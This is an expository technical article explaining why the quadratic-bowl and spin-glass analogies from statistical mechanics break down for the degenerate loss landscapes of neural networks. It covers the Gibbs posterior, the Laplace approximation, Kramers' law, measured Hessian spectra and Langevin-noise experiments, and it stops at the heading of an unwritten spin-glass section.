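# Why Classical Statistical-Mechanics Analogies Fail for the Degenerate Loss Landscapes of Neural Networks

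## Learning as thermal physics, and what makes a minimum degenerate

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the bulk properties of matter, such as pressure and heat capacity, from the probabilities of its microscopic states. Researchers have applied its methods to machine learning since the second half of the twentieth century, and the two subjects share a good deal of mathematics. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as a height above each point in the space of possible parameter values. The physical analogy treats the loss as an energy and training as a warm system settling into low-energy states.

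In its weakest form, the analogy is an undisputed identity between two formulas. Stronger versions add a claim about the shape of the low-loss region. Neural networks cause difficulty for these versions because their best parameters typically form connected curves and surfaces, which sometimes cross, whereas the minima in textbook cases are separate points.

### One formula in two vocabularies

Suppose a model gives an observation x the probability p(x|w) when its parameters have the value w. For n independent observations, the average negative log-likelihood is

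Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w),

which is small when the model gave high probability to what actually occurred. For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of unit variance, Lₙ is half the mean squared error plus a constant, so ordinary regression falls under the same scheme. A Bayesian statistician begins with a prior φ(w), a weighting of parameter values before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observation. Since a product of likelihoods is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, the resulting posterior distribution has the form

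ρ(w|data) = φ(w) exp(−βn Lₙ(w)) / Zₙ(β), where Zₙ(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−βn Lₙ(w)) dw.

At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. It is also the Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium distribution in which a state's probability is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), with nLₙ(w) as the energy and 1/β as the temperature. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, matches the terms to those for physical systems with random interactions, with the random training data corresponding to the interactions.

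| Statistical mechanics | Learning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic state | Parameters | w |
| Energy | Negative log-likelihood of the whole sample | nLₙ(w) |
| Weighting of states | Prior | φ(w) |
| Random interactions | Training data | x₁, …, xₙ |
| Gibbs distribution | Posterior | ρ(w\|data) |
| Partition function | Marginal likelihood (at β = 1) | Zₙ(β) |
| Free energy | Negative log marginal likelihood (at β = 1) | Fₙ(β) = −(1/β) log Zₙ(β) |

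The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior, and Bayesians use it to compare models. As in physics, most other quantities of interest follow from the logarithm of Z. Its first derivative with respect to β is minus the average energy, and its second is the variance of the energy, n² Var(Lₙ). *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) develops the parallel between this variance and specific heat. Raising β above 1 sharpens the posterior, which concentrates on the maximum-likelihood parameters as β → ∞.

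Sample size acts like an inverse temperature because β and n enter the exponent only as the product βn. Take two parameter settings with equal prior weight whose average losses differ by 0.01, and set β = 1. After 100 observations the better setting is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other; if the gap persists, after 1,000 it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as probable. Balasubramanian (1996), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, accordingly read the Bayesian evidence for a model as a partition function at temperature 1/n. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, adopted the same convention and described the effect in physical terms: with few data many parameter values remain plausible, as a hot system roams over many states, while with many data the posterior closes in on the best ones. (In this convention the energy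 is Lₙ itself and the factor n belongs to the temperature. The exponent is the same.)

Adding data lowers the temperature, but unlike cooling alone, it also changes the energy function Lₙ. By the law of large numbers, Lₙ approaches the population loss L(w), the average over the whole data distribution, so the randomness of the energy shrinks as data are added.

Two other uses of thermal language differ from this one. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) list the noise of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as an "effective temperature". SGD is the standard training method, which follows the gradient of the loss on small random batches of data. Its effective temperature belongs to the training algorithm, and Bayes' rule does not require it to equal 1/n. Huang and Deng also match very large networks with the thermodynamic limit, in which the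 number of parameters goes to infinity. Letting n grow while the network stays the same size is a low-temperature limit, and the two limits can give different answers.

### What "classical" refers to

Older physics and statistics provide two pictures of the loss landscape. In one, every minimum is a quadratic bowl, like the potential around the resting point of a mass on a spring. The posterior then shrinks to a Gaussian around a single best parameter, with variances proportional to 1/(βn), and the Laplace approximation relies on this. In *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob (2026) describes the belief that such basins and their curvatures fully control learning as "largely-defunct", although many practical tools still use the approximation.

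The other picture comes from spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random and conflicting signs. If each atom's orientation is wᵢ = ±1, the energy is −Σ Jᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ − Σ hᵢwᵢ, with random couplings Jᵢⱼ and an external field hᵢ. No arrangement satisfies every coupling, and the system has very many metastable valleys separated by barriers. Early work on deep networks applied this picture to their loss surfaces. Huang and Deng point out that this work assumed independent variables and redundant parameters, and that these assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures.

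Neither picture follows from the Gibbs formula. The integral Zₙ(β) is well defined even when the lowest values of the loss lie along a line or a set of intersecting surfaces. Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, the Bayesian theory of models with degenerate minima, keeps the Gibbs distribution but drops the assumption that minima are bowl-shaped, recovering bowls as a special case. The first objection to the classical analogies is therefore about geometry. The second is about equilibrium. SGD noise varies with direction and with position in parameter space, so, as Huang and Deng stress, training need not settle into any Gibbs distribution.

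### Bowl, valley and crossing

The excess population loss K(w) = L(w) − min L is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else. The minimum set is the set of points where K = 0. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of K, and its eigenvalues at a point are the curvatures along the principal directions. A minimum is degenerate if at least one of these eigenvalues is zero. Two parameters, a and b, are enough to show the important cases.

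The loss K = a² + b² is an isolated bowl with its only minimum at (0, 0). Both eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 2, and a step of length r from the minimum in any direction raises the loss by r².

With K = a², the parameter b has no effect. The minimum set is the whole line a = 0, which forms the flat floor of a valley, and the eigenvalues at each of its points are 2 and 0. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) call the general version of this case minimally singular, meaning that near every best parameter, K is a sum of fewer squares than there are parameters, and the minimum set is a smooth surface. This differs only mildly from the bowl, because dropping b leaves an ordinary bowl in a.

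The case K = a²b² is different in kind. It arises from about the smallest network one can write down, f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Let the correct output be zero for every input, so that the observations are pure noise, y = ε, with unit variance. The population loss is half the mean of (ε − abx)², and because the noise is independent of x the cross term vanishes:

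L(a, b) = ½E[ε²] + ½a²b² E[x²].

The first term is a constant. Choosing the scale of the inputs so that E[x²] = 2 leaves K = a²b².

This loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minimum set consists of both coordinate axes, two valleys that cross at the origin. At a point (0, b) on one axis, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2b² and 0. The curvature across the valley falls from 2 at b = 1 to 0.02 at b = 0.1, and reaches zero at the origin, where the whole Hessian is zero. From the origin, one can move along either axis without raising the loss, but moving along both at once raises it, by t⁴ at the point (t, t). No change to a smaller set of coordinates turns this into a bowl, because the number of free directions is different at the origin than elsewhere on the axes.

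The crossing depends on what the network has to learn. If the correct function is θx with θ ≠ 0, the same calculation gives K = (ab − θ)², whose minimum set is the hyperbola ab = θ, a smooth valley with two branches that do not cross. A finite sample has a similar effect even when the true function is zero. The product ab that best fits the noise is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², typically a small nonzero number of order 1/√n, so the minimum set of the sample loss is a hyperbola instead of the cross found in the population loss. This is why the mathematician Daniel Murfet, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (episode 31, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*), specified that the theory describes the geometry of the population loss.

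In Watanabe's terms, a model is regular for a given data distribution if it has one optimal parameter and the Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues; otherwise it is singular. The loss a⁴ + b² has a unique minimum but is still singular, because at its minimum it has no curvature in the a direction. Murfet and colleagues instead define regularity through the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. They call a model regular if this matrix has only positive eigenvalues and different parameters give different predictions, while *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the matrix condition one parameter at a time. At a parameter that reproduces the data distribution exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of K, so the definitions seldom differ in practice.

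A small but nonzero Hessian eigenvalue does not make a minimum degenerate. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) distinguishes "sloppy" directions, along which the predictions respond weakly but measurably, from directions in which the response vanishes as one approaches the minimum set. This distinction matters for interpreting experiments because researchers who compute Hessians of trained networks consistently find a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, and such a numerical spectrum is compatible with exact degeneracy, extreme sloppiness, or a mixture.

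### Where networks get their flat directions

For some architectures, exact degeneracy follows from the formula for the network and doesn't have to be measured. ReLU, the most common activation function in textbook examples, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every α > 0. Consider a hidden neuron that contributes q·ReLU(wx + c) to the output. Multiplying w and c by α and dividing q by α doesn't change the network's output. As α varies continuously, the parameters trace out a curve of constant loss, and each hidden neuron has its own such curve. For one neuron without a bias c, fitting the function θ·ReLU(x) with θ > 0, the curve is the hyperbola qw = θ, with both weights positive. Murfet and colleagues conclude that in a feedforward ReLU network the Hessian of K is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true function.

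Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have far more of this freedom. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*), so any invertible matrix can be inserted between them, together with its inverse, without changing the head's output. For a head with key dimension 64 and full-rank matrices, that gives 64² = 4,096 flat directions, not counting the similar freedom between the value and output matrices.

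Other activation functions lack the rescaling property. Networks with tanh units, for example, allow only a change of sign in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. They become degenerate when they have more neurons than they need. A neuron whose output weight q is zero contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can take any values. If the incoming weights are zero, the neuron outputs zero and q can take any value. Near the point where both are zero, the contribution q·tanh(wx) is approximately qwx, so the larger network has the same crossing valleys as a²b².

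Spare neurons can also cancel each other. Two neurons with identical incoming weights affect the output only through the sum of their output weights, so shifting output weight from one neuron to the other changes nothing. If the output weights are q and −q, the pair contributes nothing, and their shared incoming weights can take any value. Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, calls it weight annihilation when nonzero weights combine to an effective weight of zero.

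Permuting neurons is a different, discrete kind of symmetry. Exchanging two hidden neurons, with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten distinct neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. But an exchange jumps to a distant point in parameter space and cannot be made in small steps, so it creates no flat direction at the minimum. In one dimension, the loss (a² − 1)² has the same kind of symmetry. Changing the sign of a swaps the minima at a = 1 and a = −1, and the curvature at both is 8. The model counts as singular because its optimum is not unique, yet each minimum is a nondegenerate bowl. At low temperature, one can therefore compute the partition function for a single bowl and multiply by the number of copies, provided the prior weights them equally.

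Spare neurons change this too. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Şimşek and colleagues that adding one extra neuron to each layer of a minimal tanh network joins all the permuted copies into one connected set. If the idle neuron is given neuron A's incoming weights and A's output weight is gradually transferred to it, A becomes idle and can take over the role of neuron B. The network's function stays the same throughout, and enough of these moves can swap any two neurons.

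Rescaling and permutation symmetries hold at every parameter because they come from the architecture alone. Hoogland calls such symmetries generic. Idle and cancelling neurons add freedom only at particular parameters, where an output weight is zero or two sets of incoming weights are equal. If all degeneracy were generic, the classical picture would need only a modest repair. One could fix the scale of each ReLU neuron by convention and remove the redundant coordinates, and the remaining landscape might well consist of bowls. Murfet conceded as much on AXRP, calling generic symmetry on its own "a boring technical thing". Murfet finds the subject interesting because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy, which no single change of coordinates can remove.

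It is harder to say how much of parameter space these special points affect. For ReLU networks whose layers never widen, or whose layers are all wider than the input, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that a positive-volume set of parameter settings has no symmetries beyond rescaling and permutation. In experiments they cite, such settings were more common in wider networks and less common in deeper ones. But the same line of work also found that two parameter settings can compute the same function and still differ in the number of independent ways a small parameter change alters it. Special points may occupy no volume and still shape the loss around them, as the origin does in a²b².

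Regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights, removes some flat directions. Adding γ(a² + b²) to (ab − θ)², with θ greater than γ and γ positive, replaces the hyperbola with two isolated minima at a = b = ±√(θ − γ), and the formerly flat direction acquires a curvature of 4γ. The attention head keeps up to 2,016 of its 4,096 flat directions, because rotations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. In the Bayesian dictionary the penalty is a Gaussian prior, and the exponent multiplies the loss by n but not the prior. Relative to the loss per observation, γ therefore shrinks as 1/n, and the valley floor flattens again as data accumulate. An engineer who instead holds γ fixed as the dataset grows has changed the energy function itself.

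## The view that each minimum is a quadratic bowl

Near a nondegenerate minimum, any smooth loss is approximately a quadratic bowl, and the approximation improves closer to the minimum. The gradient is zero there, so the quadratic term is the first in the Taylor series that can change the loss. As data increase, a Bayesian posterior concentrates around the minimum and the cubic and higher terms matter less and less, which is a theorem for regular models. With the bowl approximation, a few heights and curvatures are enough to compare models, predict how the loss fluctuates under noise, and estimate how long a noisy system stays in one minimum before reaching another.

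### The Laplace approximation

Let ŵ be the parameter value that minimises the sample loss Lₙ, and let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of the Hessian H there, all positive. If uᵢ is the displacement from ŵ along the i-th principal direction, then

Lₙ(w) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ Σ hᵢuᵢ².

The Laplace approximation puts this expression into the partition function (at β = 1) and treats the prior as constant over the small region that matters. The d-dimensional integral then splits into d Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2π/(nhᵢ)):

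Zₙ ≈ φ(ŵ) exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) ∏ √(2π/(nhᵢ)).

Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ).

Only the first two terms grow with n. Their sum, which statisticians usually double, is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for comparing models without computing any integral. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises the number of parameters. With 1,000 observations, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood of the whole sample by more than ½ log 1,000 ≈ 3.5 to improve the score.

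The penalty arises because the posterior narrows as n grows. Its width along direction i is 1/√(nhᵢ), so a hundredfold increase in data narrows the plausible range of every parameter tenfold. For each parameter, the share of the prior that still fits the data falls by a factor of ten, which adds log 10 = ½ log 100 to the free energy. The curvatures hᵢ affect only a term that does not depend on n, so the only information the BIC uses about the model is its best fit and its number of parameters.

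### Thermal energy and escape times

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added isotropic noise, dw = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW, where W is Brownian motion and T the temperature. Its long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−L/T). In a bowl this is a Gaussian with variance T/hᵢ along direction i, so the average energy in that direction is

½hᵢ × T/hᵢ = T/2.

In a quadratic bowl at temperature T, each direction with nonzero curvature adds T/2 to the average excess loss, regardless of how curved it is. A stiff direction fluctuates less than a soft one, but each unit of movement raises the loss more, and the two effects balance exactly. This is the equipartition theorem. With r curved directions, the average excess loss is rT/2, and its slope with respect to temperature, the heat capacity, is r/2. Warming the system slightly and measuring how much the loss rises therefore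 gives the number of curved directions without computing a Hessian. A displacement along direction i, which has curvature hᵢ, decays as exp(−hᵢt), so its relaxation time is 1/hᵢ at every temperature.

For a landscape with several bowls, Kramers' law (also called the Eyring–Kramers law) gives the average time a Langevin system takes to move from one minimum to another over the lowest saddle between them:

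E[τ] ≈ (2π/|μ|) √(|det H(saddle)| / det H(minimum)) exp(ΔL/T).

Here ΔL is the height of the saddle above the starting minimum, and μ is the single negative Hessian eigenvalue at the saddle. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, derives the formula in one dimension. The exact mean time is a double integral of exp([L(z) − L(y)]/T)/T, whose integrand peaks where y is at the minimum and z is at the top of the barrier. Applying Laplace's method at each place gives the factors √(2πT/L″(minimum)) and √(2πT/|L″(saddle)|). Their product, divided by T, is the one-dimensional prefactor. Kramers' law thus uses the quadratic approximation at both the minimum and the saddle. Mathematicians fully proved the many-dimensional version only in 2004.

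The ratio of determinants makes precise the idea that noise favours wide minima. Lowering one curvature at the starting minimum by a factor of 100, with everything else fixed, makes the average stay there ten times longer.

### Equipartition in language-model training

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models with a loss landscape that already allows for nearly flat directions. It models the landscape as a river valley, L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x², with steep quadratic sides across x and a floor that descends slowly along y. During training, x should quickly settle into a thermal distribution while y drifts down the valley floor.

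An SGD step across the valley changes x by −η(ax + noise), where η is the learning rate and the noise has standard deviation σ. When aη is small, the variance of x settles at ησ²/(2a). The average loss due to these fluctuations is a/2 times this variance, or ησ²/4. The curvature a cancels again, so the learning rate acts as a temperature, up to constants. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient, a simplified version of Adam, the average loss is √(π/32)·ση per valley direction.

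To test this, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 for most of the run, then lowered it over the last 1,000 steps to a final value η that varied between runs. Except at small η, the validation loss increased linearly with η, as 3.145 + 110η. They estimated σ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ from the gradients of different batches, and with this value the slope implies about 5 million valley directions, or 4% of the parameters. The loss rose again when η was below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to cooling the system too fast for it to stay in equilibrium, and they derive a better schedule for a single valley, in which the learning rate first halves and then falls roughly as 1/t.

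The model also predicts an entropic force. If the valley's width changes downstream, the fluctuations in x push y towards the wider part on average. Liu and colleagues looked for this force by comparing runs with stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 and the same final rate. The losses nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, with slightly lower values for the smaller rates. They inferred that the valley narrows a little on average and that the force is weak, at least early in training.

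The straight line is good evidence that the thermal description is useful. The figure of 5 million is less secure because it depends on assuming equal noise in every valley direction and an optimiser without momentum. The analysis also treats the river as straight and ignores weight decay, which the paper acknowledges. The equilibrium applies only to the valley sides, because the variance ησ²/(2a) goes to infinity as a approaches zero, and a perfectly flat direction has no steady state.

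*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) rejects the idea that the learning rate η acts as a temperature. It tests minibatch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and their combinations against a fluctuation–dissipation criterion, which requires the strength of random fluctuations to match the system's response to a push. None met the criterion. A higher learning rate sped up training but did not help the network cross barriers. This result counts mainly against using Kramers' law with η in place of T. Fluctuations within a single valley could still grow in proportion to η, as Liu and colleagues found, even if the noise does not carry the network over barriers as heat would.

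### What one zero eigenvalue does

If one curvature h is exactly zero, its factor in the Laplace approximation, √(2π/(nh)), is infinite, because the integrand no longer falls off in that direction. The approximate free energy is then minus infinity, however well or badly the model fits. The true partition function remains finite because the prior limits how far the parameters can go. For the valley K = a², with a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, direct integration gives Z ≈ ½√(π/n). The excess free energy is therefore about ½ log n + 0.12, and b contributes no term that grows with n.

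A common remedy, called damping, is to add a small number ε to every Hessian eigenvalue. A flat direction then contributes ½ log(nε/2π) to the free energy. This is finite, but it changes by ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 for each tenfold change in ε, and the data do not determine ε. In the example above with n = 10,000, the exact excess free energy is 4.73. Damping gives 5.65 with ε = 10⁻³ and 2.20 with ε = 10⁻⁶. For an attention head with 4,096 flat directions, each tenfold change in ε shifts the result by about 4,700, enough to reverse almost any comparison between models.

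Damping also leaves a penalty of ½ log n for each flat direction, so it penalises parameters that have no effect as heavily as those that do. The damped Gaussian narrows as data accumulate, even though the real valley floor does not get shorter. Making ε shrink as 1/n removes this error, but that is equivalent to choosing a Gaussian prior, whose width must then be justified. Hoogland, in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, calls adding ε to repair the fit "a dirty, insidious practice" because the zero directions carry information about the network.

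When the minimum set is a smooth surface, there is a better repair. At each point y of the valley floor, apply the Laplace approximation only across the r stiff directions, then integrate along the floor:

Zₙ ≈ exp(−n min L) (2π/n)^(r/2) ∫ φ(y) / √(det H⊥(y)) dy,

where H⊥ is the Hessian restricted to the stiff directions. (This uses the population loss for simplicity.) The penalty becomes (r/2) log n. The difference can be large. The GPT-2 run described above processed about 4.9 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models predict. Counting all 124 million parameters, the BIC penalty would be 0.28 per token; counting only the 5 million estimated valley directions, it would be 0.011.

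The repair depends on the integral along the floor being finite, and at a crossing it isn't. For K = a²b², the curvature across the valley at the point (0, b) is 2b², so the integrand is proportional to 1/|b| and its integral diverges at b = 0. Close to the crossing the valley becomes so wide that its sides reach the edge of the square, and a Gaussian no longer describes its cross-section. This happens once |b| falls to about 1/√n. Stopping the integral there leaves an extra factor of log n, and the exact calculation for the same square prior gives

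Z ≈ (√π / 4√n)(log n + 1.96).

The crossing valleys therefore have 3.3 times the weight of the single valley a² at n = 100, and 7.9 times at n = 1,000,000. Two identical valleys that never met would have twice the single valley's weight at every large n. The ratio for the crossing valleys grows with the logarithm of n, and no choice of r can reproduce that growth.

Counting stiff directions can fail even without a crossing. For the loss a⁴ + b², the correct penalty is ¾ log n, because the integral of exp(−na⁴) over a shrinks as n^(−1/4) and the integral of exp(−nb²) over b shrinks as n^(−1/2). Counting gives only ½ log n, because the Hessian at the minimum has one positive eigenvalue. Singular learning theory covers all of these cases by replacing r/2, where r is the number of stiff directions, with the learning coefficient.

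Kramers' law breaks down in a similar way. The predicted waiting time becomes infinite if the starting minimum has a zero eigenvalue, and zero if one of the positive eigenvalues at the saddle is replaced by zero. Berglund and Barbara Gentz show in *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) that the waiting time then depends on higher-order terms. They call such cases "in a sense not generic" in the potentials they study, but in neural networks the architecture can produce them. When one direction at the saddle flattens from quadratic to quartic, Berglund's review gives a prefactor proportional to T^(1/4) instead of zero. In *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (2022), Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari bound the transition time from above when minima and saddles are flat. Their bound replaces curvatures with the size of the smallest surface separating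 the two minima and the distance between the minima.

These extensions still describe movement over a barrier. Two solutions on the same connected valley floor have no barrier between them, so a Langevin system can move from one to the other by diffusion. As the temperature T falls, the diffusion time grows only as 1/T, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially in 1/T.

### Measured Hessians

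How much this matters in practice depends on the Hessians of real networks. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed every Hessian eigenvalue for networks of about 5,000 parameters. After training, most eigenvalues were near zero and a few were much larger. Enlarging a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits left the large eigenvalues almost unchanged and added small ones.

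Part of the explanation is simple counting. For a network f with one output and a per-example loss ℓ, the Hessian of the sample loss is

H = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ″ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇²fᵢ.

Each term in the first sum is a matrix with at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so with n examples and d parameters, the sum has at most n nonzero eigenvalues and at least d − n zero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues argue that the second sum becomes small as the errors shrink. But the d − n bound depends on the number of examples, and it guarantees no zero eigenvalues once there are more examples than parameters, as in the GPT-2 run.

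In one experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained networks on artificial data made of 2 to 50 clusters and found roughly as many large eigenvalues as clusters. For tanh networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, however, the widest gap in the spectrum separated only two or three large eigenvalues, whether the data had 2, 5, 10 or 20 clusters. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) finds that depth alone can also produce a gap in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. In the idealised case it analyses, with L layers learning a map of rank r from d₀ inputs to d_L outputs, the matrix corresponding to the first sum has r² large eigenvalues, each about L times as large as those in the next group, and (d_L − r)(d₀ − r) zeros. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank 10, that makes 100 large eigenvalues, 1,800 intermediate ones and 8,100 zeros.

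A lopsided Hessian spectrum is not necessarily degenerate. In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Arjevani and Field derived the spectrum for networks with d inputs and d hidden neurons that learn to imitate another network of the same size. Of the d² + d eigenvalues, d + 1 grow in proportion to d, while most of the rest stay near constants between about 0.09 and 0.41. Only d eigenvalues (100 of 10,100 when d = 100) are close to zero, one for each neuron's rescaling freedom. They also proved that the spectra at the global minimum and at several kinds of poor local minimum agree, up to corrections that vanish as d grows, so curvature does not distinguish good minima from bad ones, at least in this model.

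Later measurements at larger scales confirm the general shape. Huang and Deng also report that the bulk of small eigenvalues has heavier tails than the standard random-matrix law predicts. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated spectra for language models by comparing gradients at nearby parameter settings. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, separate large eigenvalues appeared when the comparison step was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At the much smaller and larger steps they tried, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They estimate the typical numerical error at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in a common 16-bit format, so the method cannot distinguish a zero eigenvalue from a sufficiently small one.

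The same measurements also suggest that a trained network may not be at a minimum, which is a more basic problem. Sagun and colleagues still found small negative eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Their estimate is coarse, because it used only ten steps of an iterative method, and they computed it on Wikipedia text, which may not resemble the model's training data. A quadratic bowl fitted at a point with negative eigenvalues would wrongly imply that the point is a minimum.

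Sagun and colleagues also questioned whether separate bowls exist. They trained an image classifier with batches of 1,000 examples, then continued with batches of 32. The second solution was about one percentage point more accurate. The loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two solutions, although earlier researchers would have placed the second in a different, wider basin. Because the second run continued from the first, the result is weak evidence about networks trained independently, but it shows that a difference in curvature and accuracy doesn't establish that two solutions lie in different basins.

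### Rescaling changes the sharpness

Researchers often use the large Hessian eigenvalues as a measure of sharpness and expect flat minima to generalise better. This measure is unreliable because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the eigenvalues without changing the function the network computes. For a neuron with incoming weight w, outgoing weight q and loss K = (qw − 1)², the Hessian at any positive solution of qw = 1 has eigenvalues 2(q² + w²) and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at q = w = 1 and about 200 at w = 10 and q = 0.1. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and Huang and Deng repeat it in their review. Arjevani and Field's spectrum likewise holds for one choice of scale, with every outgoing weight equal to 1.

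The objection doesn't affect the full Laplace formula for a regular model, because changing a parameter's units changes both the prior density and the determinant of the Hessian, and the two changes cancel. Nothing offsets the change in a raw eigenvalue. Sharpness still matters for training, because gradient descent takes its steps in a particular set of coordinates. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when a curvature exceeds 2/η. In the example, this limits η to 0.5 at the first solution and to 0.01 at the second. Sharpness can therefore predict how an optimiser behaves near a solution, but it doesn't by itself indicate how good the function is.

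### Fluctuations that only look quadratic

An experiment with controlled noise can test the bowl picture. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) trained a small ReLU network on 300 random points with random labels from three classes. The network had three hidden layers and about 900 parameters, enough to fit every label. Once Adam had brought the loss almost to zero, they switched to Langevin dynamics at a range of temperatures, using all the data at every step so the only noise was what they added.

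As equipartition predicts, the loss rose to a steady level, with a mean and standard deviation both proportional to T. In a quadratic landscape with N stiff directions, the loss should follow a gamma distribution with shape parameter α = N/2 and scale T. The measured distributions fitted this form well, and the fitted scale matched the actual temperature over several orders of magnitude. The fitted α implied about 20 to 60 effective stiff directions, with slightly fewer at higher temperatures. (The paper's text at one point says α is twice the number of stiff directions, but its formula makes it half.) Most training examples contributed almost nothing to the loss. The effective number that did contribute was close to α, so roughly 10 to 30 points near the boundaries between classes constrained the network.

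In a quadratic bowl with curvature h, the relaxation time of the fluctuations is 1/h at every temperature. Jules and colleagues found that it scaled as 1/T instead, varying by four orders of magnitude over the temperatures they studied. They then computed the Hessian at 1,000 points visited by the dynamics. Its eigenvalues, which measure curvature, grew in proportion to T, and dividing them by T made the distributions from different temperatures coincide.

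Together, the two trends imply a fixed distance, the square root of the product of T and the relaxation time, over which the loss becomes uncorrelated with its earlier values. Jules and colleagues tested this by switching off the gradient and letting the parameters diffuse away from the starting point. The loss hardly changed up to about that distance and rose by orders of magnitude beyond it. The region therefore resembles a flat floor with steep walls more than a bowl.

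The shape of the walls follows from the loss function. For classification, networks usually minimise cross-entropy, minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, and with the network approximated as linear in its parameters, the loss on a single example depends on one direction θ in parameter space:

ℓ(θ) = log(1 + e^(kθ + c)) ≈ Be^(kθ), with B = e^c,

where the approximation holds when the example is classified confidently and correctly. At temperature T the parameter drifts freely over the flat side until it reaches a height comparable to T on the wall. Differentiating an exponential twice gives ℓ″ = k²ℓ, so the average curvature is k² times the average loss. If the average loss is proportional to T, the curvature must be too, and the relaxation time, roughly the inverse of the curvature, goes as 1/T.

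The average loss is indeed nearly proportional to T. Jules and colleagues computed it with the floor cut off at θ = −θ*, where another example would presumably begin to constrain the network:

⟨ℓ⟩ ≈ T / (kθ* + log(T/B) − 0.577).

The denominator changes only logarithmically with T. With k = B = 1 and θ* = 20, lowering T from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the average loss by a factor of 8.7, which would be hard to distinguish in a noisy experiment from the factor of 10 that proportionality would give. The ratio ⟨ℓ⟩/T also falls slightly as the temperature rises, consistent with the small decline in the fitted number of stiff directions. In this example the ratio is about 0.06, far below the ½ that equipartition assigns to a quadratic direction. One exponential wall therefore need not count as one stiff direction, and the fitted figure of 20 to 60 is best read as an effective number.

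The cut-off is necessary because the exponential has no minimum at any finite θ. If a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output weights makes it more confident and keeps lowering the cross-entropy. The sample loss then has no minimum at which to compute the Hessian that the Laplace approximation needs. This difficulty is separate from the zero eigenvalues in the previous examples, and it depends on the loss function. For regression with squared error, the same linear approximation gives an ordinary quadratic, as Jules and colleagues note in their supplement. Language models trained on varied text also differ, because the next word is often uncertain and the loss penalises overconfident predictions.

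Still, the experiment limits what the GPT-2 result can establish, because a linear rise in loss with temperature failed to distinguish exponential walls from a bowl. A quartic valley would also produce a straight line under Langevin dynamics, with T/4 per direction instead of T/2. Measuring curvatures or relaxation times at several learning rates would be a sharper test of the quadratic valleys that Liu and colleagues propose. In their model, the curvature at a given point along the river should not depend on the learning rate, and the relaxation time, counted in steps, should vary as 1/η because larger steps cover the same distance in fewer updates.

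## The view that loss landscapes are like spin glasses

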